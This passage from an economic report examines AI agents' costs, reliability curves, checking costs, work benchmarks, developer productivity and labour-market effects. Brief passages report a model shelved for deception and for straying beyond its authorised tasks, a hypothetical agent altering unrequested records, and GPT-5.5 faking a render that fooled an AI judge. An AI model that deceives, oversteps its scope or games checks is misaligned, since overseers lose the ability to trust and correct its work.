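A long horizon has little economic value if the agent costs more than the person it replaces. Ord therefore asks how the "hourly" cost of agents is changing. He divides the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon by the time a human would need for it. If running an agent costs $20 for a task that would take a human two hours, its hourly cost is $10.

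Ord read the costs off a METR chart of how agents' time horizons lengthen as spending on tokens rises. Each model becomes less efficient as it approaches its limit. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest point but $13 near its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, about the same as a human. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, so Ord found "moderate evidence" that real-world use would increasingly lag behind METR's trend. He warned that METR had only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, and that the true prices might be several times lower.

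Critics objected that the chart shows the maximum budget per task, not the typical cost. An agent may need a large budget to complete a few very long tasks, which raise its horizon, while spending far less on most others. The critics calculated from METR's records of individual attempts that a successful attempt at a task near a model's horizon cost about 3% as much as paying a human to do it, with no upward trend.

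This is closer to what a company would pay, although it leaves out failed attempts, and agents may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks. Cost doesn't yet seem to be a serious obstacle for software work. If compute became ten times more expensive, an agent that now costs 3% as much as a person would still cost less than a third as much.

Another reply in *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, based on an argument by OpenAI, is that the value of AI may rise exponentially along with its costs. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because his hourly measure already accounts for longer tasks being worth more.

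The price of a completed task depends even more on the agent's horizon than on the price of compute. *Agent economics* (2026) assumes that an agent takes 80 steps per hour of human work, at about $0.22 a step for short tasks and more for long ones. One attempt at a 40-hour task then costs about $950. In this model, an agent with a five-hour horizon would need 256 attempts on average, costing about $243,000 in total, while a person would cost $6,000. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would need two attempts and cost about $2,000, including some human review.

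These are only rough illustrations, because the essay's model has since been revised and real agents often fail repeatedly at the same task. But they suggest that a compute shortage would raise the cost of long tasks mainly by delaying better agents.

### How many agents could existing chips run?

Even if AI agents are cheap, the supply of chips limits how many can run at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's AI chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second. If the chips did nothing else, that would be enough for 5 million to 200 million simultaneous agents at 100 tokens a second each. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes the same speed and estimates 6.8 million full-time "AI workers", near the bottom of that range.

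These numbers depend heavily on how many tokens count as an hour's work. Aschenbrenner equated 100 tokens with a minute of human thought, and by that measure the same chips would match 300 million to 12 billion people. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put OpenAI's capacity alone at about 7 million workers in October 2025, but stressed that AI couldn't do all the tasks people can.

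The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, according to an Epoch AI index that takes account of chips' memory and the connections between them as well as their raw computing capacity. Raw computing capacity alone grew 2.6 times. Demand for tokens still appears to be growing much faster than supply. While that continues, a company that uses more chips to serve customers has fewer left for training its next model.

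## How much does unreliability reduce the value of long tasks?

An agent that completes half of its 40-hour tasks is dependable only on much shorter ones. With the illustrative costs used below, it would save a firm money on tasks of up to about 16 to 23 hours. If missed errors cost ten times as much, the limit would fall to about three hours or less. Cheap, accurate checking can recover much of the lost value, but a lot of office work is hard to check.

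### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p. If the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step month-end accounting close about once in 23,000 attempts. If it got 99.9% of steps right, it would complete the close 37% of the time.

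Real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length in human time. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. The 50% horizon h then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and the chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5^(t ÷ h).

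Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The longest task an agent can complete at a success rate s is h × ln(s) ÷ ln(0.5). With a horizon of 40 hours, this gives:

- 80% success at about 13 hours
- 90% at about 6 hours
- 99% at about 35 minutes
- 99.9% at about three and a half minutes.

### Where the model fits and where it fails

Ord found that this one-parameter model fitted METR's early 2025 data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were fairly close to the prediction, but later models have done worse at 80% reliability than the constant failure rate implies. The table uses METR's figures for GPT-5, as reported by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, and METR's February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6.

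| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but even 5.3 hours, the bottom of Cotra's range, would imply an 80% horizon of 1 hour 42 minutes, well above METR's figure.

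People don't fit the constant-rate model either. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed about 6% of the time at six hours and less than half a percent of the time at 12, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% for 12 hours, but that is the figure for six.) People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the average may mix strong and weak performers.

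Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k).

If k is 1, this model is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent does worse on short tasks than Ord's model predicts and better on very long ones. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less often overall, but k was not clearly related to model size. Ord gave up the constant failure rate because of these estimates, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

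The next table compares the three curves for an agent with a 40-hour horizon. It uses 0.6 for k, which Ord considers typical, and sets the slope of METR's curve to 1.

| | Constant failure rate | Hamilton's curve | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 13 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Longest task at 99% success | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |

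There isn't enough data to tell which curve is right at high reliability. Hamilton's curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for another seven. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has 228. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, so an agent that is 99% reliable on two-minute tasks may be nearly as reliable on half-hour ones.

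The choice of curve affects how long firms would have to wait for dependable agents. In 2025 METR found that 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at almost the same rate. If all horizons now double every 3.6 months, an agent with an 80% chance of completing 40-hour tasks would arrive six to ten months after one with a 50% chance. An agent with a 99% chance would arrive just under two years after the 50% agent if the failure rate is constant, and about three years after it with Hamilton's curve.

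### Do agents get better as they go along?

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that a falling hazard curve can't establish that agents become less likely to fail once they survive the early part of a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. An agent with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the rest would succeed on 47% of 10-hour tasks and 44% of 20-hour tasks. Doubling the length would barely lower its success rate, even though its failure rate stays constant throughout each task. By 10 hours it would have failed nearly all the hard tasks, and it would rarely fail the easy ones.

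*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes another explanation that fits about as well as Ord's. It treats a longer task like a higher-rated chess opponent, instead of as a longer series of equally hard steps.

Controlled experiments that follow individual steps have found error rates that rise during a task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that matched common words with numbers. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right, but the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, kept a correct total for 15 turns less than half the time.

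The researchers then edited the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors a model's history contained, the more likely the model was to make another on turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories full of mistakes. Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh without referring back to their earlier answers.

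Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions without reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one error per 10,000 steps.

Sinha and colleagues also use p^n to show that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test, but the agent could handle tasks ten times as long. Progress that looks slow on short tests may therefore still have a large economic effect. However, their task of adding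 numbers is artificial, and it is easier to get exactly right than deciding whether an invoice belongs in March.

Making a task longer can also make its early steps harder. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* tested this with chains of simple equations, in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. The drop was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and longer lists caused about half of it. This is evidence against treating a long task as a short task with more steps added at the end, at least for small models on this kind of problem.

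### What a failure costs

Whether a given success rate is good enough depends on the costs of checking the work and putting it right. Suppose a firm gives a task to an agent and has someone check the result. If the checker finds a failure, a person does the task instead. If the checker misses it, the firm suffers a loss. The expected cost is

a + v + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × H + m × L],

where

- a is the cost of running the agent
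- v is the cost of checking
- p is the agent's chance of success
- H is the cost of having a person do the task
- m is the share of failures that the checker misses
- L is the loss from a missed failure.

In an invented example, suppose a is $20, v is $100, H is $400, m is 0.1 and L is $5,000. Each failure costs an average of 0.9 × $400 + 0.1 × $5,000 = $860. At 80% success, the expected cost is $120 + 0.2 × $860 = $292, which is less than the $400 cost of paying a person. At 50% success, the expected cost is $550, so the firm would do better without the agent. The two options cost the same at a success rate of about 67%.

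If all these costs grow in proportion to the length of the task, the 67% threshold applies at every length. The success rate of an agent with a 40-hour horizon falls to that threshold at about 23 hours with a constant failure rate and at about 16 hours with Hamilton's curve. If L is $50,000, the threshold rises to about 95%, and the longest worthwhile task shrinks to about three hours with a constant failure rate and about half an hour with Hamilton's curve. Buyers therefore learn little about useful task length from the headline horizon unless they also know what a missed error costs.

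The quality of checking matters almost as much. If the checker misses 30% of failures instead of 10%, the expected cost at an 80% success rate rises from $292 to $476, and using the agent no longer saves money. Cheaper compute makes little difference, because halving the cost of running the agent saves only $10.

A very reliable agent brings a further saving, because the firm can stop checking. The cost is then a + (1 − p) × L:

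| Success rate | Cost with checking | Cost without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $550 | $2,520 |
| 80% | $292 | $1,020 |
| 90% | $206 | $520 |
| 99% | $129 | $70 |
| 99.9% | $121 | $25 |

Leaving the work unchecked becomes cheaper than checking it once the agent succeeds more than about 97.6% of the time. Below that rate, the firm still pays $100 for every check, and a better agent mainly reduces the cost of failures. Above it, the firm no longer needs the checker, which is another reason the gains from AI could come late and then quickly.

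The formula favours the agent by assuming that the checker never rejects good work. It also favours people by assuming that they never make mistakes, although the accountant who would otherwise do the close makes some.

### Retries, checks and smaller tasks

Nguyen and Fithian found that attempts at the same task mostly end the same way, so an agent that fails once is likely to fail again. Rerunning the agent therefore helps less than it would if the attempts were independent. Three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time.

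Retries can raise the expected cost. In the example with 80% success, retrying once before calling in a person lowers it from $292 to $273 if the attempts are independent. If the agent always fails again on tasks it failed once, the expected cost rises to $396, because the firm pays for another attempt and another check, and the checker gets a second chance to miss an error. Running a model several times and taking the most common answer may not help much either. Sinha and colleagues found that this only slightly increased the length of the tasks models could complete.

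Automatic checking helps more when it is accurate. Suppose a set of software tests costs $2 to run and misses 2% of failures. Even an agent with a 50% success rate then has an expected cost of $268, compared with $400 for a person. Such tests are common in coding but less so in a finance department. A program can confirm that the accounts balance, but it can't easily check whether a manager's estimate of unpaid bills is believable. Tests can also pass work that a careful reviewer would reject, as METR found when it judged agents' code as a whole.

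Splitting a long task into parts limits how much work each error ruins. If a 40-hour task has a 50% chance of success and a person must redo all of it after a failure, the expected repair takes 20 hours. Splitting it into eight five-hour parts, each checked before the next begins, would reduce that to about three hours with a constant failure rate, or about seven with Hamilton's curve. The checks are essential because starting a part from a wrong answer would carry the error forward. When the equation-solving model restarted from a correct answer at step 24, its error rate on the later steps fell back to the level of a short task. However, some work is hard to divide, and every extra check takes time.

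For some problems, one success among many failures is enough. An agent that has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If each attempt costs $20 and checking is almost free, a success costs $400 on average. Repeated attempts are useful in searches for a mathematical proof, a faster algorithm or a security flaw, where a program can check whether a result is correct. They don't work for a month-end close, because the firm has no independent way to tell which of 50 sets of accounts is correct.

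### Knowing which tasks will fail

In January 2026 the economist Joshua Gans published a model of "artificial jagged intelligence". As Econlib explains, AI can handle one request very well and give a confident wrong answer to a seemingly near-identical one. Buyers mostly see average quality, such as a benchmark score, but need to know how reliable the system is on their own task. A legal assistant who sees an AI handle 95% of contracts very well may trust it on a routine clause that it gets wrong.

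Gans pictures knowledge as a line with known points, where answers are less reliable when the question falls into a wider gap between points. More scale adds points and narrows the gaps. But questions fall into wide gaps more often than narrow ones, which is called the inspection paradox. If a line has one gap of length 1 and another of length 9, the average gap is 5. A random question falls into the longer gap nine times in ten, so the average gap around a question is 8.2. Adding points that split each gap into ten equal parts makes answers more reliable, but the average gap around a question is still 64% wider than the average gap.

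The cost example gives a rough value for this missing information. Suppose an agent that averages 80% succeeds 99% of the time on three-quarters of its tasks and 23% of the time on the rest. A firm that knows only the average pays $292 a task. A firm that can tell the two kinds of task apart would let the agent do the easy ones unchecked for $70 each and pay people $400 each for the others, an average of about $153. Knowing where the agent fails nearly halves the cost without any improvement in the agent. The saving will be smaller in practice because few firms can sort their tasks so cleanly.

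### Is reliability improving?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from the average success rate. They first released the paper in February 2026 and have since extended it to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tools fail.

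They score reliability on four dimensions:

| Dimension | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use similar actions and cost a similar amount |
| Robustness | how well the success rate holds up when tools fail, formats change or a user words the request differently |
| Predictability | whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
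| Safety | how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is |

The overall score averages the first three. Safety stays separate, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

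Part of this gap comes from how consistency is defined. If an agent succeeds on a share q of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is (2q − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, as do five failures, but four successes out of five score only 0.36. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it four times in five therefore becomes less consistent, although any customer would prefer the improved agent. The measure is meant to separate consistency from capability, and it does, but a flat reliability score doesn't mean that customers see as many failures as they did two years ago.

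Their results on predictability bear more directly on Gans's problem. Newer models are better calibrated: when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But a model that reports 80% on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated and gives no help in deciding which results to check. Deciding that requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on tasks the agent gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The firm in the example would therefore struggle to identify its easy tasks from the agent's reported confidence. The evidence is limited to two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and the τ-bench results cover only 26 airline tasks.

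Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when no one reviews its work. Coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because programmers check the output. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for the person checking it. This matters for the largest forecasts because Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker would have to work for weeks without close supervision.

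The newest models in the study also broke rules less often. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and severe ones were rare. Even rare violations can determine whether an agent is fit to run unattended. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the delay was short. But checking finished work, as in the cost example, may not catch this kind of failure. An agent could close the books correctly and also change records nobody had asked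 it to touch, and an accountant who reviewed only the final accounts would probably miss the changes.

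## What have AI agents changed in real work and in the economy so far?

AI agents can now complete about two-fifths of the freelance projects in a demanding test, and they have changed the way many programmers work. Investment in AI and the revenue of AI companies are growing very fast. Yet in mid-2026 economists found only small effects on national productivity and employment. Few firms were using AI intensively, and the best agents had not yet come out.

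### Whole freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can do work that people are paid for. They collected 240 projects, mostly past jobs by freelancers on Upwork. One client wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover. Another wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone, with a 3D model and realistic images. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

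The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the freelancer, so a project that is nearly good enough counts as a failure.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. The score has since risen very quickly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), which gives the latest figure.

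| Date | Best result | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models account for only part of the rise. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety found this critic especially useful but gave no figure for its effect. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%.

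If every attempt used its full $150 budget, an agent with a 15.8% success rate would cost about $950 per acceptable project, more than the average freelancer charged. At a 41.3% success rate, the cost would be about $360. Most attempts probably cost less than $150, but the client would also have to find out which projects were acceptable.

Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure of savings called "autoflation", the percentage fall in the total cost of all the projects when clients use the cheapest acceptable option for each one. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an agent can do only the first, for $10. The total falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%, although the automation rate is 33%. The measure leaves out the cost of failed attempts, so it somewhat understates the cost of using agents.

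The latest score of 41% applies only to the projects tested, not to all remote work. The researchers left out projects that required talking to the client, waiting for results or building the parts of a website that users don't see, because these are hard to test in a standard way. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work.

### Can an AI judge the results?

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens and inspects the files. It adjusted the judge to match human decisions on older models, then tried it on two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. People had therefore rejected at least 65% of the projects that the judge accepted.

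One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't show that model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice, and agents are still weak at using such programs. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can help to track progress, but a firm that relied on it to check finished work would accept a lot of bad work.

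### Why did GDPval give such a different picture?

In February 2026, AI looked far more capable on OpenAI's GDPval, where the top score was 74%, than on the Remote Labor Index, where it was about 4%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two tests in detail.

OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picking ones in which people do much of their work on computers. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer from a price list. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%, for a total of 74%.

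| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | mostly past freelance jobs | professionals wrote them for the test |
| Typical output | images, video, audio, 3D models | text, spreadsheets, slides |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

Scoring rules and missing information explain little of the gap, since both tests count a tie with the human as a success and give the AI everything it needs. Within the Remote Labor Index, agents do no worse on projects that took people longer, so task length doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Agents finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

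The type of output is a better explanation. Language models are good at writing reports and filling in spreadsheets, but much worse at operating design software and noticing visual flaws. The early agents' poor equipment also lowered their scores on the Remote Labor Index, though probably not by much. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the researchers improved the software and extended the time limit.

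OpenAI published no GDPval scores for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, so it is unclear whether the gap has closed. Even a perfect score on either test would not show that an agent can do a whole job. The agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one answer, without having to ask what the client meant or know how the company usually does things. Brand and Burnham therefore expect agents with high scores to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

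### Work inside a company

Epoch AI's tests on its own work come closer to an ordinary job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the background information and use the right tools. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available points. Yet when Hong tested six models in November, including the newer Fable 5.2, none met the standard for an employee.

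These results are consistent because the 65% includes credit for partly finished work. A chart with correct data and an unreadable legend might earn most of the points, but someone would still have to fix the legend before the chart could be published.

A pass-or-fail score can also make steady progress look sudden. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and found broad, continuous improvement with little evidence of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. The Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in about five months, but many of the newly accepted projects may have been almost acceptable before. A client who rejects nearly acceptable work would see the same jump.

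### Software developers with and without AI

Programmers adopted agents early, so software has the longest field evidence. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they thought it had made them faster. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

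In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concludes from the larger follow-up trial that newer models probably do speed developers up, but that the trial can't measure the effect reliably. Some developers refused to take part, and some participants held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks were equally long without AI, it would cut total time by 25%. But if the developer entered only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the measured saving would be zero.

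Developers also began to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on a single task a poor measure of productivity. For example, a task might take a developer 40 minutes alone and an agent an hour. Measured task by task, the work takes 50% longer with AI. But a developer who starts three agents together finishes three tasks in an hour, compared with one and a half alone. METR is now exploring other methods, such as estimating time savings from records of what coding agents did.

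Developers use these tools a lot, though there is no reliable figure for how much time they save. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents more than doubled from late 2025 to mid-2026, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

When METR (2025) gave an agent a small set of tasks from the developer trial, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Automatic tests check whether code does certain things correctly. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is easy for others to understand, fits the rest of the project and is properly documented.

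METR found a similar problem in March 2026 with SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real software problems. Many of the changes that passed its tests would not have been good enough for maintainers to merge. Scores on such benchmarks therefore overstate how much finished work agents produce.

The rejected code may still be useful. Human programmers also have changes sent back, usually with comments and a chance to revise them. An agent that produces a working draft in ten minutes may save time even if a developer spends half an hour cleaning it up. But reviewing takes more work as the amount of code grows. This may be one reason Demirer and colleagues linked agents to a much larger rise in code changes than in finished releases.

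### The case of Anthropic

AI companies should benefit from coding agents more than almost anyone, because their staff write a lot of software, get new models first and know how to use them. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by June 2026, and the company's October securities filing put the share above 90% for September. In May, Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier.

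Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it for less important purposes, and an agent may use a hundred lines where a careful programmer would use forty.

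Staff estimates of productivity gains are also doubtful. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined a reported fourfold gain. Taken literally, that gain would make AI as useful as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely. In May, METR judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and its framing of the questions.

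METR then studied the company from the inside. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main figures:

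- Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

We can use the last figure to estimate AI's own contribution. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the new pace is only 1.4, AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast. Both results are far below the eightfold increase in code, which makes sense because research also requires good ideas and time for experiments to run.

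Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This supports the view that agents can add progress beyond what extra training compute provides. Compute may still be essential to the acceleration, because agents and the experiments they run both need it, and Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year.

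Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could show one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration is stronger when unreleased models are included. Anthropic also had a reason to make its progress look fast, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

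Even so, this is the best evidence that agents have sped up a whole organisation's work. It measures progress on benchmarks rather than the value of what the company produces. Conditions at the company are also about as favourable as they could be, so the speedup is likely to be smaller at a bank or a hospital.

### Freelancers, call centres and layoffs

If AI were replacing many workers, the effects should appear early in freelance markets, where clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (SmarterArticles, 2026) summarises a study by Siddiq and Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work that language models do best. Education, experience and ratings became less useful for predicting which freelancers got hired, while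 hourly rates became more useful.

Agents that complete whole projects probably caused little of this, because the best could complete only about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index when the data ended. More likely, clients began using chatbots for small writing jobs, or decided a cheaper freelancer with a chatbot was good enough. Demand has also grown for some new kinds of work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. Both companies profit from such projects, but the finding is plausible and means the 7% isn't the net effect on freelancers.

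Call centres are another likely place to find early effects. Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data, reported in October 2026 that call centre employment worldwide had grown for more than a decade until December 2023 and had since fallen by 5.3%. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. This timing is consistent with AI being a cause but doesn't prove it, since companies also move customers to websites and apps. Employment has also fallen far more slowly than the models have improved.

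Some companies blame AI for job cuts. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites figures from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas that attribute more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts attributed to AI are about 1% of an ordinary six-month total. The true number could be higher, because companies can stop hiring without announcing it, or lower, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting that sales are weak.

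### Investment, revenue and productivity

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the national evidence, completing most of their analysis in June 2026. The clearest effect they found was a sharp rise in investment in data centres and their equipment. This investment adds to GDP immediately, except for spending on imported chips, which don't count as US output.

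The AI boom has also raised prices. Memory chips have become more expensive because data centres need so many of them, and software prices have risen, perhaps partly because of new AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise the overall inflation rate, although AI may lower costs later if it makes firms more productive.

AI companies' revenue has grown even faster than investment. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold. If Anthropic has a fifth of the two companies' revenue and OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.8-fold.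 Once Anthropic has half, the total grows almost sevenfold, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

Todd later put the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. That is unusually high for such young businesses, but only about 0.1% of world output. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, since they can stop paying at any time, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce.

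Carollo and colleagues found small and mixed effects of AI on employment, mainly among people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. US productivity has grown faster in recent years, but they attribute this largely to causes other than AI, because most of the improvement began before generative AI had spread. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the change is yet to come.

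### Why are the national effects still small?

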